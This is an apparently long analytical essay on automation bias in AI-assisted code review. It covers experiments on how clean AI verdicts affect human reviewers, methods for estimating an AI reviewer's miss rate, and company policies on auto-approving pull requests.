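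The effect of rarity is also hard to counteract. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* lists seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including slower responses and a second searcher. People detected more rare targets only when the researchers mixed in short bursts of trials with many targets and told people how they had done, but this also led to more false alarms.

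### How far the laboratory results carry over

The students in the flight simulator were earning course credit, and no real aircraft was at risk. The mammogram experiments used far more cancers and far more software failures than readers see at work, which is why Alberdi and colleagues warn against applying their figures directly to clinics. They also point out that both groups saw the same cases, so the unusual number of cancers is unlikely to explain the difference between the groups.

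Another objection is that people often distrust automated advice. Medical Economics reported in 2026 that in about 75% of studies on algorithm aversion, people override an algorithm even after hearing that it is more accurate. The effect is strongest in highly trained experts. But this distrust may do little to stop developers from relying on a clean verdict. A sceptical developer can dismiss a finding with one click, but to act on her doubts about a clean verdict, she has to read all the code. That would fit the results of Taib and colleagues, whose readers resisted the AI's false alarms but went along with it when it flagged nothing.

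Training has helped less with omission errors than with commission errors. In her second experiment, Skitka gave one group the usual instructions, told a second that they must verify every instruction from the aid, and taught a third about both kinds of error and how to avoid them. The third group followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 in the first group. But omission errors did not differ significantly among the three groups. Adding the word "Verify" to the aid's messages had no significant effect on either kind of error. It could hardly have reduced omission errors, because the aid displayed no message for the events it missed.

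Some studies find that people do better with AI overall. *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, a 2025 study led by Jessie Gommers, had radiologists read 150 mammograms, half with cancer. With AI support, they were better at rating cancers as more suspicious than healthy cases. They also looked at less of the breast, and AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo* reports that they spent more time on the areas the AI had flagged. This looks like reasonable reliance, because their ratings improved.

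That result is compatible with the large losses when AI misses a cancer. Suppose an AI misses 10% of cancers, and readers detect 32 percentage points fewer of those, as in Taib and colleagues' experiment. This lowers detection across all cancers by 3.2 points, which readers can offset by detecting about 3.6 points more of the other 90%. A study that reports only the average would then show no harm from the AI, even though readers had become much worse at catching its mistakes. Averages can also hide changes in individual decisions. In the British trial, the program made no significant difference to overall accuracy, but readers' decisions with and without it differed in about 28% of cases.

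Code review also differs from all of these tasks. A developer can run the code, ask its author a question or write a test, while someone reading a mammogram has only the images. But a mammogram is always four pictures of the same part of the body, while a pull request could contain almost anything, and the flaw may be a missing line. Experiments with programmers are therefore better evidence of how much a clean verdict changes the way people review code.

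## What human reviewers do after the machine has reported

No published experiment appears to have shown developers the same flawed change with and without a report of no issues, so we have to infer the effect of a clean verdict from studies of related situations. In the closest experiments with programmers, some developers receive an AI review that lists problems, and others are told that an AI wrote the code.

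### Starting from an AI review

*Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) describes the most relevant experiment. Twenty-nine developers with professional experience reviewed small Java and Python programs, such as a to-do list and a tic-tac-toe game. The researchers had planted 48 issues in 12 programs. The issues ranged from duplicated code and misleading comments to logic errors.

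The developers produced 72 reviews, 24 in each of three conditions. In the first, they worked alone. In the second, they started from a review by ChatGPT running GPT-4, an older model. In the third, they started from a review that the researchers had written to name every planted issue but presented as automatic output. Developers could keep, edit or delete the comments they received and add their own.

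| | Working alone | With ChatGPT's review | With the complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all 24 reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Total time (median) | 37 minutes | 42 minutes | 50 minutes |
| Confidence, from 1 to 5 (average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

ChatGPT's reviews identified 42% of the planted issues on average, and developers who were given these reviews kept most of what ChatGPT reported. Yet they reported no more of the planted issues than developers who worked alone, and the extra issues in their reviews were mostly minor. If they had kept everything ChatGPT found and caught half of the rest, they would have reported about 71% of the planted issues. Some of the shortfall may be because the issues ChatGPT missed were hard for people too.

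Developers given ChatGPT's review also seem to have searched less widely. They added an average of 4.7 issues of their own, while those working alone found 7.7. A typical review covered about as much code in every condition, but developers who started from the same AI review tended to comment on the same lines.

Developers given the complete automated review kept its roughly four issues and added 5.6 others. They also took longer than those working alone, although the differences in time and confidence were not statistically significant.

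The estimated effect of ChatGPT's review on the odds of finding a planted issue was almost exactly zero. But the study included so few reviews that it can't rule out a sizeable effect in either direction. A 95% interval calculated from the published standard error runs from half the odds to double.

One of ChatGPT's reviews gave a clean verdict on a program with four planted issues, the Python version of a stopwatch. With 24 reviews spread over 12 programs, probably about two developers saw that verdict, and Tufano and colleagues don't report their results separately. Those two or so reviews may be the only controlled evidence on how professional developers respond to a false clean verdict.

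### Comments as reminders

An earlier experiment gives a more favourable picture of the effect of existing comments. In *Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli, 2020), 85 developers each reviewed one of two Java changes, each containing two bugs of one type and one of another. About half saw a comment, apparently from an earlier human reviewer, that pointed out one of the two bugs of the same type.

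In the first change, the matching bugs would crash the program if it received a missing value as input. Developers rarely look for this, because they expect the code that supplies the input to have checked it. Of the 21 who saw the comment, 13 found the second such bug, compared with 2 of the 17 who saw no comment. In the second change, the comment concerned a mistake in handling an unusual case, which reviewers normally look for. There, 10 of 22 found the second bug with the comment and 8 of 25 found it without, which was not a significant difference.

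The researchers had expected the comment to distract people from the other type of bug, but found no significant loss. Across both changes, 27 of 43 developers (63%) found that bug with the comment, and 30 of 42 (71%) found it without. Chance could easily produce an eight-point gap in a group this small, but a real loss of that size could also go undetected.

Comments can evidently widen a reviewer's search when they raise a kind of problem she wouldn't have considered, which a clean verdict can't do. On the invoice route, a comment about one missing ownership check would probably have led the colleague to look for others, but the AI's only comment was about missing invoice numbers.

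Some developers who missed a bug said they had assumed the tests covered all the unusual cases. Passing tests are also an automated report of no problems, so such reports may make people check less. The evidence is weak, because the developers were explaining their mistakes afterwards and everyone saw the same tests.

### Confidence in AI-written code

*Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) reports that Perry and colleagues found in 2023 that developers using an AI assistant introduced more security bugs and were more likely to believe their code was secure. We can't infer from this how people review code now, because the study was about writing code and the assistants were far weaker than current ones. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026), which proposes a new experiment on repairing vulnerabilities, calls the evidence from human studies "mixed yet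 concerning".

A more recent experiment, *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), asked 86 Python programmers to judge AI-generated assertions, which are statements in the code about what should be true when it runs. They judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and reported similar confidence in both. If each judgement was a choice between accepting and rejecting, they accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones. Their acceptance was therefore weak evidence that an assertion was right, with a likelihood ratio of 0.69 (51% divided by 74%).

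Other experiments vary what reviewers believe about who wrote the code. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. People had written all of the original code, but the researchers labelled some parts as the output of a fictional AI tool. Participants spent more time looking at the labelled code, up to 60% more where it was complex. The length of their eye movements, which the researchers used to measure thoroughness, stayed about the same. The researchers didn't score whether participants found the faults in the files, so it's unclear whether the extra time helped.

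By contrast, *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026) found that telling reviewers whether the author had used AI did not bias their reviews, while the author's seniority did. The two results may differ because one study marked specific lines and the other put a single sentence in the commit message. Neither study tested how reviewers respond to a verdict. A label naming an AI as the author may make reviewers suspicious, while a clean verdict offers reassurance, so longer looks at labelled code don't show that developers will read cleared code carefully.

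### Review activity in real projects

Records from working projects show what people do outside experiments, but it is much harder to tell why they do it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines 196,212 pull requests at a software company that had set out to double its output with AI. Between January 2024 and April 2026, the share of pull requests with an AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a human reviewer's written comment fell from about 39% to 21%.

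This decline is what we would expect if developers relied on the AI reviewer, but they also had far more to review, because the number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025 and the number of reviewers only 1.5-fold. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month, as before, and approved roughly twice as many without a comment. Late in the study the company also began to approve some changes automatically, which caused part of the decline. He and colleagues don't separate pull requests that the AI cleared from those where it reported problems.

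They found no rise in the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change, which is some evidence against a sudden drop in quality. But developers reverse a change only after someone notices a problem.

*Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024), a before-and-after study, found no consistent change in how often human reviewers commented after a company introduced an AI reviewer. Overall, human comments per pull request fell from 0.31 to 0.28, a drop small enough to be due to chance. The rate doubled in one project, fell from 0.37 to 0.08 in another, and stayed level in a third.

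Familiarity with AI authors may also reduce scrutiny. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), Yu, Jia and colleagues followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests written by AI agents. The reviewers' approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second, and their comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth to 0.79 in the last. In the same projects, approval rates for human-written pull requests fell. The researchers think habit explains the pattern better than justified trust, but they didn't measure code quality, so they can't rule out that the agents' code improved.

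A general shortage of attention could produce similar numbers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that in open-source AI research projects, human comments per thousand changed lines declined on all kinds of pull requests, including those with no sign of AI use. Many changes also have no recorded human review to study. Of 33,596 agent-written pull requests in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 61.4% had no recorded review and another 22.6% had reviews only from AI agents.

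Developers can also be quite dismissive of AI reviewers. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (2025) found that 60% of valid human comments led to code changes, compared with 0.9% to 19.2% of valid AI comments, depending on the tool. This is evidence about how people treat findings, and dismissing a finding is easier than double-checking a clean verdict.

### What developers and OpenAI have noticed

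In a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 46% of developers worried that over-reliance on AI was making reviews shallower. They had found useful ways to handle the other severe problems, such as imprecise or badly presented comments, but not this one. The survey measures concern, and earlier experiments on automation give reason to doubt that people can accurately report how much they rely on it.

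In a talk about OpenAI's automated reviewer, Trębacz said that people at the company had started to rely on it for verification and might assume that its thumbs-up meant the code was safe to deploy. OpenAI tracks how often issues "remain unavoided" as a proxy for the size of this problem. She described the problem as "not that prominent now" but gave no figures, and the proxy leaves out flaws that nobody has identified.

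Trębacz also described how trust in the reviewer can grow. More than once she thought a comment on her code was wrong, and found that the AI was right only after an hour of investigation. Experiences like hers are a good reason to take the reviewer's findings seriously. A developer might naturally also come to trust it more when it reports no flaws, though these experiences don't show how many flaws it misses.

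### The missing experiment

Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, list automation bias as an open challenge and call for experiments on whether reviewers verify AI output before acting on it. For clean verdicts, the basic design is simple. Every developer reviews the same flawed change, such as the invoice route, and chance decides which of three pages each one sees:

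- The first page says that the AI reviewer found no issues.
- The second doesn't mention an AI review.
- The third says that the AI reviewer found no issues and adds its measured miss rate for this kind of flaw.

The main measure would be whether the developer identifies the missing ownership check. The researchers could also record how long each developer reads, which other files they open, whether they run the code, and how confident they are in their decision.

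Each developer should review a series of mostly sound changes, because a series full of flaws would make them suspicious. Some of the changes should come with correct AI findings, so that developers see the AI reviewer do useful work, as they would in their jobs. The stated miss rate must match the AI reviewer's actual miss rate in the experiment.

The study would need more people than the existing ones had. Suppose 60% of developers find the flaw without seeing a verdict and 40% find it after seeing a clean one. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 97 developers per group. If the clean verdict lowered detection only to 50%, they would need nearly 390 per group.

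A drop in detection wouldn't by itself show over-reliance, because it can make sense to check less after a good reviewer has cleared a change. To tell the two apart, the experiment could use two AI reviewers, one that misses 10% of such flaws and one that misses 60%, and let each developer gain experience with one of them. Developers who rely on a reviewer sensibly should search harder if theirs is the worse one. If both groups search equally little, they are probably reacting to the green mark and ignoring how reliable the reviewer is.

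The wording on the third page needs testing too. In the earlier calculation, Claude Opus 5.5 missed 26% of vulnerabilities, but only 0.8% of the changes it cleared contained one. A developer who sees the first figure might mistake it for the chance that the change in front of her is flawed, and spend far too long on it. If she sees the second, she might not read the change at all. Both figures accurately describe the same reviewer, so it would be worth showing each to a separate group.

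Another group could see a change that received a clean verdict after revision, with a closed AI comment beside the flaw, as the colleague at the invoicing company did. Tufano and colleagues' results suggest that comments draw people to the lines they mention, but the results don't show what people do once someone has marked the problem there as fixed.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) tests whether language models that audit code for vulnerabilities rely too much on a static analyser's assurances. It also tests several remedies, including having the model commit to a judgement before it sees the analyser's result, and the same design would work with human reviewers.

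### Remedies and how far anyone has tested them

Tufano and colleagues recommend that developers review the code themselves first and use the automated review as a further check. Their experiment had no group that worked in this order, so the advice is an inference from their results. The best support for it comes from other kinds of task. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a 199-participant experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) on cognitive forcing functions, which make people think when they might otherwise just accept an AI's answer. These reduced over-reliance but did not eliminate it, and they made the system less pleasant to use. Explanations of the AI's answers did not reduce over-reliance.

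The mammogram experiment suggests that telling people to read the code first may not be enough, but a review tool could enforce the order by hiding the AI's report until the human reviewer has submitted her comments. It would have to hide findings as well as clean verdicts, because otherwise reviewers could infer a clean verdict from the absence of findings. Reviewers would then spend time finding problems the AI had already found. They would also get any useful reminders late, so they would need a chance to look again after seeing the report.

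Kamalı and colleagues describe the formal inspections of the 1970s, in which trained teams worked through written checklists and sometimes found as many as 80% of errors before testing began. That figure reflects the whole process, including preparation and meetings, and none of those teams had an AI verdict. One attraction of a checklist is that its questions stay the same whatever the AI reports. "Who is allowed to read this record?" would have prompted the colleague to look for the ownership check. But *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that experienced reviewers may learn to satisfy forced steps with meaningless text, and ticking a box without checking takes even less effort.

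*Towards debiasing code review support* (Jetzen, Devroey and colleagues, 2024) presents prototypes built to counter two other problems in code review, decision fatigue and confirmation bias (the tendency to favour evidence that fits what one already believes). Reviewers received some of the techniques well, but the tests measured usability, not the number of bugs found. A technique's popularity could be a misleading guide to how well it works, because the steps in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment worked partly by being inconvenient.

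A report could also state what the AI examined, which might help a developer notice that it never opened the file that matters. But this could easily make matters worse by making the review look thorough. In Yang and colleagues' study of changes to agents' instruction files, 39.5% of the AI reviewers' comments tidily summarised the change without judging it. *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026) notes a lack of research on making AI reviews more transparent.

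Research on other tasks suggests which details would be useful. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A list of thirty files that the AI opened is hard to check, but a person can take a minute to check a statement that the AI signed in as one firm, requested another firm's invoice and got an error. On the invoice route, that statement would have been false. No one has yet tested whether reports like that help people catch more flaws.

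Companies could test some of these ideas on real pull requests. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes randomised trials of a tool that writes patches in response to reviewers' comments. When reviewers could see the patches, they spent 5.5% longer looking at each change, apparently because they felt responsible for checking the patches too. Collapsing the patches for reviewers removed the increase. A company could likewise hide the AI's report from a random half of its reviewers, then compare how long each half spends on changes that the AI cleared. That would measure effort under normal working conditions. To measure how many more flaws reviewers miss when they see the report, the company would also need changes whose flaws it already knows.

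## Checking a reviewer's misses and deciding what may merge

A reviewer's output can't show what it missed, so a team has to find those flaws some other way. The easiest ones to find are those that have already caused trouble.

### Replaying past incidents

In a replay, the team restores the project to its state just before a change that later caused an incident, then runs the reviewer on that change. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, did this with Codex. OpenAI's *Datadog uses Codex for system-level code review* (2026) reports that the engineers responsible for each incident judged that Codex's feedback would have made a difference in just over ten cases, about 22% of the incidents, more than for any other tool Datadog evaluated.

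That is a miss rate of about 78%. There were roughly 50 incidents, judging by the figures, so the true share found could plausibly be from 13% to 35%. The test was hard because all of these changes had already got past human reviewers, like the kernel bugs in Sashiko's test. But the share found may be overstated, since engineers who know how an incident happened may read a warning into a vague comment, and OpenAI published the result as a customer story.

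Deciding in advance what counts as a hit reduces the hindsight problem. For the 12 vulnerabilities PRGuard had discovered, Chen and colleagues specified the version of the code, the target vulnerability and the scoring criteria before running either reviewer. A correct comment about another problem shouldn't count as a hit. Pereira and colleagues put such comments in a separate category, "valid suggestion". The team should also hide the later fix from the reviewer and include a repaired version of each change, as Yang and colleagues did, to learn how often the reviewer clears sound code.

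A list of past bugs will contain mistakes. *PROBE* (2026) built a benchmark of 2,457 bugs that maintainers had fixed, checked 100 of them by hand, and rejected 12. An AI agent rejected 17 of the same 100, but only six of those were among the 12 rejected by hand. If 12% of a team's replay cases aren't real flaws, even a perfect reviewer will appear to miss 12%.

A replay also leaves out every undiscovered flaw. From the rate at which maintainers fixed the bugs, *PROBE* estimates that people would fix 7,200 to 9,400 within ten years, roughly three to four times the number in the benchmark.

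### Planting flaws

A team with few past incidents can estimate the reviewer's miss rate by planting flaws in copies of ordinary changes. Suppose it plants 60 and the reviewer finds them all. A reviewer with a true miss rate of 5% would do this with probability 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%, so the team can be 95% confident that the miss rate for flaws like these is below about 5%. After zero misses, the upper bound is roughly three divided by the number of planted flaws, so a bound of 1% takes about 300 flaws. If the reviewer misses six of the 60, the measured miss rate is 10% and the upper bound is about 19%.

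If the reviewer finds all 60 planted flaws, the team should suspect that the flaws were too easy, like many of those in NIST's Wireshark test. The best model in SecPRBench missed 22% of real vulnerabilities, and a reviewer with that miss rate would have less than one chance in a million of finding all 60.

Delaitre and colleagues, who ran that test, wanted each planted bug to use the program's existing data flow, look like something a person would write, and cause trouble only for a narrow range of inputs, since developers would soon notice one that always did. They also wanted each bug to come with an input that triggers it, to prove that it's real. Planted bugs can also interfere with each other. If the first one always crashes the program, the second can never happen, so the NIST team checked for interference after adding each bug.

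Missing checks are easier to plant realistically. Chen and colleagues left one protective step out of real security fixes and used the complete fixes as the sound versions. The invoicing company could copy its past pull requests for routes that check ownership, then delete the check from the copies. The resulting miss rate would apply to new routes without an ownership check. It would be weak evidence of how often the reviewer misses a change that removes the check from a shared function.

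Once a team has a set of replayed and planted flaws, it can test the reviewer on them again whenever the reviewer changes. Stark writes that the software company Ona treats swapping the AI model as a material change to the policy for automatic approval.

### Auditing clean changes

A team can estimate how many of the changes an automated reviewer has cleared are flawed by having people closely examine a random sample of them.

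The auditors will miss flaws too. If they find three flaws in 200 cleared changes and typically catch half of the flaws present, the best estimate is six flaws, or 3%. If they find none in 60, the 5% bound covers only flaws they would have caught. Allowing for the half they miss raises it to about 10%. Planting a few flaws among the audited changes would show what share of flaws the auditors catch, and would give them something to find. The auditors also shouldn't know which changes the AI cleared.

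When flaws are rare, an audit must cover many changes to have a good chance of finding one. If 0.8% of cleared changes are flawed, a random sample of 60 will contain no flawed changes 62% of the time. A small team might therefore audit only a random sample of the cleared changes where a flaw would do serious harm.

Counting incidents takes much less work but misses far more problems. In *How we taught AI to approve pull requests (not just review them)*, Bates reports that Customer.io, a marketing software company, had no production incidents from 500 pull requests that AI had approved. By the same arithmetic, the incident rate is probably below 0.6%. But a problem counts as an incident only once somebody notices it, so those 500 could still contain an undetected flaw like the one in the invoice route.

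Bug reports from users can also help estimate the chance that the next bug a user meets will be a new one. *An Upper Bound on the Probability* (2026) divides the number of bugs that users have met exactly once by the total number of encounters with bugs, which on average slightly overestimates this chance. If 200 reports include six bugs reported only once, the estimate is 3%. The method depends on users reporting what they find, and a customer may not report a bug that lets them read a competitor's invoices.

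Some teams use a second AI as the auditor. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the developer paddo (2026) describes a log of 51 reviews by a second model, each of a change that Claude had already passed. The second model found a serious bug in 29 of these reviews (57%). That figure is not an estimate for ordinary changes, because developers may well seek a second opinion mainly on changes they have doubts about.

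A team can start auditing the reviewer before giving it any authority. Dash0's *AutoMerge approves your pull requests* describes a product that begins in a dry run, posting its decisions as comments without approving anything. The team can compare those decisions with people's decisions on the same changes, ideally made before they see the comments.

### Estimating the total from two reviewers

Two reviewers working separately can provide an estimate of the flaws that neither found. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way and call the method capture-recapture. Suppose one reviewer finds 30 flaws, another finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The second reviewer found 18 of the first one's 30, or 60%. If it finds 60% of all flaws, then its 24 are 60% of the total:

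total ≈ 30 × 24 ÷ 18 = 40

Together the two found 36 different flaws, so about four remain unseen. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026) gives a variant that adds one to each count and subtracts one from the result, which makes the estimated total here 39.8. It credits Eick and colleagues with bringing the method to software inspections, where they applied it to 13 review sessions without knowing the true number of defects. Briand and colleagues later tested it on four documents with between 15 and 29 known defects each.

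One pull request rarely has enough flaws for this estimate, but a team can pool the counts from many. *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection* (2017) points out that the totals are enough if they separate the flaws both inspectors found from those only one found. Someone therefore has to decide whether two comments describe the same flaw. If the team fails to match three of the 18 pairs, the estimated total rises from 40 to 48.

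The larger problem is that the method assumes reviewers miss bugs independently of one another. The next table shows the method's results for pairs of tools in tests where researchers knew which bugs the code contained.

| Pair | Found by the first | Found by the second | Found by both | Estimated missed by both | Actually missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 sol and GPT-5.6 sol, on SecPRBench | 202 | 148 | 144 | 2 | 59 |
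| NIST's tools E and H, on Wireshark | 12 | 12 | 10 | 0 | 61 |
| NIST's tools B and C, on Wireshark | 13 | 17 | 6 | 13 | 51 |
| Static analysers and fuzzers, by automatic matching | 40 | 43 | 10 | 99 | 39 |

In the first three rows, the two tools find more of the same bugs than they would if their misses were independent, which makes the estimate of remaining bugs far too low. Fuzzers and analysers are good at finding different bugs, so their small overlap makes the estimate too high. For two similar reviewers, the four unseen flaws in the example are best read as a minimum.

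With more reviewers, a team can use models that account for some flaws being harder to find than others. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) describes several, which use the number of bugs found once, twice and so on. These models can do little to account for a flaw that no reviewer can recognise, because it never appears in the counts.

### Checks that add most to a clean verdict

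Because of the same correlation, a second clean verdict from a similar reviewer adds little assurance. GPT-5.6 sol caught only 6% of the vulnerabilities that GPT-6 sol missed. Suppose a cleared change at the invoicing company has a 0.8% chance of containing a flaw, and half of that risk comes from missing ownership checks. A second model that catches 6% of the remaining flaws would lower the chance to about 0.75%. An automatic test that signs in as one firm and requests another's invoice would lower it to 0.44% if it caught 90% of the missing ownership checks and nothing else.

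Whether a test can catch a flaw depends largely on where its expected result comes from. *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) cites research showing that automatically generated tests tend to capture what a program does rather than what somebody intended. If an AI wrote a test by reading the invoice route, the test might require that any signed-in customer who asks for invoice 5013 receives a PDF. The flawed route would pass this test, and the test would fail only when somebody fixed the route.

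Fuzzing has a similar limit. A fuzzer that looks only for crashes would miss the invoice flaw because nothing crashes, but a fuzzer could catch the flaw if the team gave it the ownership rule to check after each request. A proof that no route sends one firm's invoice to another firm would cover every request, within its assumptions. For both the fuzzer and the proof, a person who knows the business has to supply the rule.

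Making the reviewer show its work can also help, but requiring it to explain problems is not enough, because a reviewer that finds no problem has none to explain. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), AI reviewers accepted 1.0% of buggy benchmark programs when they gave only a verdict, and 0.8% when they also had to explain and fix what they found. The explanations did give people something to check when reviewers correctly rejected a program, since nearly all of them named the planted change.

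A record of what the reviewer did is more useful for a clean verdict. *The Verification Stack* (Wang and Smith, 2026) describes an agent from OpenHands, which makes coding agents. The agent installs the changed software, uses it as a customer would, and posts its commands, outputs and screenshots. It also reports what it couldn't verify.

OpenHands' measurements of its separate code review bot are less helpful here. Wang and Smith count a review with no suggestions as perfectly precise, so a bot that never commented would have perfect precision. They measure recall as the bot's share of the suggestions that authors adopted, which leaves out any flaw that nobody mentioned.

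### When a human review pays for itself

A team can decide whether to add a human review by comparing its cost with the loss it should prevent. The review is worth adding when:

P(flaw after the verdict) × P(person catches it) × loss > cost of the review

The second factor is the person's chance of catching a flaw that the machine has missed. Suppose, using invented figures, that a cleared change has a 0.8% chance of containing a flaw, the person would catch it half the time, a flaw that goes live costs $20,000, and the review costs $60. The review prevents an average loss of $80 (0.008 × 0.5 × $20,000), which is more than it costs, so it is worth doing.

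| Loss if the flaw goes live | Average saving from the review | Worth $60? |
|---|---|---|
| $2,000 | $8 | No |
| $15,000 | $60 | Break-even |
| $20,000 | $80 | Yes |
| $500,000 | $2,000 | Yes |

The answer at $20,000 could easily change. If the clean verdict makes the person read less carefully and catch only a quarter of the remaining flaws, the saving falls to $40 and the review no longer pays. The 0.8% chance of a flaw is also uncertain. It matches the earlier estimate for Claude Opus 5.5, whose plausible range of 0.4% to 1.8% gives savings of $40 to $180. Running the cross-firm test first would cut the chance of a flaw to 0.44% and the saving to $44. Reviewing a change that could cost $500,000 is worth the price under any of these assumptions.

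The loss from a missed flaw should include only the harm that catching it before the merge would prevent. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* argues that small, fast releases are safer because a team can find and reverse a mistake sooner, and says merged code reaches its customers in 12 minutes on average. Fast reversal greatly reduces the harm from a broken button but does much less for leaked invoices, because another firm that has read them still knows what they contain.

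If a team has more changes than its people can review, the $60 understates the cost, because reviewing one change leaves less time for the others. The team can then rank changes by the left side of the formula and review the highest-ranked ones first.

### The case for ending mandatory human review

In *The End of Code Review*, Monperrus (2026) argues that coding agents have made mandatory human review unnecessary. He says agents can serve every purpose of review, including finding defects and passing on knowledge, at lower cost. He considers human review of AI-written code a dead end because there is too much of it and reviewers approve whatever looks right and passes its tests. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture, and regulated code for which a named person must be legally accountable.

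He is right about the volume, at least at some companies. In *How the Claude Code team does code review*, Wang (2026) says the number of changes landing each day in Anthropic's main repository grew from about 2,500 in May to more than 30,000 in September. At $60 each, human reviews of 30,000 changes would cost $1.8 million a day.

People can also approve code with little scrutiny. Vercel's *58 percent of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* reports that, before the change in policy, people had approved over half of pull requests without a comment and 18% in under five minutes. Voss describes a 2024 study of five large projects in which reviewers approved 64.7% of pull requests without a comment. Some of those reviewers may have read carefully and found nothing wrong, so their approvals are as hard to interpret as a clean verdict from an automated reviewer. A better measure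 of human review is the experiment in which developers working alone found a median of half the planted issues.

Rewind's *Review is the bottleneck now* points out that every past outage at Intercom involved a change that a person had approved. This is weak evidence about how well people review code, because if they approved nearly every change, nearly every outage would involve an approved change, however good they were at catching flaws.

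Monperrus offers no new measurements of how much agents miss. He relies partly on SWE-bench, which tests whether an agent can fix a reported problem, but a reviewer has to find unreported problems. The best models missed 22% of the vulnerabilities in SecPRBench and 28% of the bugs in CRBugBench. He also calls agent reviews deterministic, but their results vary from run to run.

Monperrus acknowledges that a model may silently approve a flawed change, and suggests requiring several independent agents to agree. In SecPRBench, however, the best trio of models still missed 27 vulnerabilities, and Monperrus helped to show that AI-written programs often share mistakes. For blind spots that an AI author and reviewer share, he recommends specialised security reviewers, but only one of the two security harnesses improved recall on SecPRBench.

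In the earlier example, 13 of the 50 vulnerabilities in 1,000 changes remained after Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the changes and developers fixed everything it diagnosed. A person who catches half of those would leave six or seven. Human review of all 1,000 changes would cost $60,000, or roughly $9,200 for each vulnerability caught. If people caught only a third, like the mammogram readers who relied on the software, it would be roughly $14,000. Human review still catches some vulnerabilities, but a team can reasonably skip it where a flaw would cost less than catching it.

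A person working alone who catches half of the 50 flaws would miss 25, so in this example dropping the AI lets more flaws through than dropping the person. The figures come from different kinds of code and flaw, so the real gap could be larger or smaller.

### A person behind every merge

GitHub took the opposite position in 2025 in *Code review in the age of AI*, saying that the developer who presses the merge button is accountable for the code, even if a model wrote it. GitHub added that AI can't settle architectural trade-offs, mentor junior developers, or decide whether a feature should exist. When Anthropic launched its reviewer, it said that approving pull requests was "still a human call". Kamalı and colleagues would keep people at key decision points to preserve judgement, accountability and the team's shared understanding of its code.

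Copilot can now approve pull requests if administrators allow it, as Smith (2026) describes in *GitHub Puts Copilot in the Approval Seat for Pull Requests*, and the Claude Code team at Anthropic merges some changes with no human approval. The team's rule is still that whoever lands a change owns it, so a person can be responsible for merging code that no one else has reviewed.

Miss rates show that naming an owner won't prevent a leak if the owner only looks at the green mark, though they can't determine who should be held responsible for one. An owner worried about invoices would probably achieve more by insisting on the cross-firm test than by reading five more lines of code.

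### Automatic approval for low-risk changes

Many companies require human approval only for riskier changes. Wang describes a classifier that decides whether each Claude Code change needs zero, one or two human approvals, though changes to some file paths always need a person's approval. Between June and September 2026, the number of merged pull requests more than doubled, and the share that the team reverted fell by more than 40%. Intercom automatically approves over 19% of pull requests with no human reviewer.

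paddo objects that every reviewer in the process is Claude. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions one pull request that went through more than fifty rounds of review overnight. A clean verdict after so many rounds is weak evidence, for the same reasons that apply to any change that is clean after revision.

Meta has published the most data. In *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta*, Adams, Banga and colleagues (2026) describe RADAR, which decides whether a change can land without human review. It first excludes certain code, such as anything subject to financial reporting law. A separate model then scores how likely the change is to cause an incident. Changes from established AI tools can qualify if they score in the safer half, while changes by people must, by default, score in the safest 5%. Finally, a language model reads the code and must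 place every edit in a safe category, such as removing unused code, with a confidence of at least eight out of ten. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that PyTorch, an open-source machine-learning project, now has a similar system for its maintainers' changes.

RADAR had landed 331,720 changes by the time of the paper. The changes it reviewed were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused incidents one fiftieth as often. Much of that difference could come from selection. Adams and colleagues give the example of a risk score that flags 10% of changes and catches 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes would then have about 13 times the incident rate of the unflagged ones, before anyone reviewed either group. The researchers say the comparison is not causal, and that developers may fix some faults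 without recording an incident.

A footnote in the paper is not very clearly worded, but it seems to mean that experts examined the incidents and thought a human reviewer wouldn't have caught any of them. If so, the second factor in the formula was close to zero for those changes, and human review would not have been worthwhile however large the loss. But the experts could only guess at this in hindsight.

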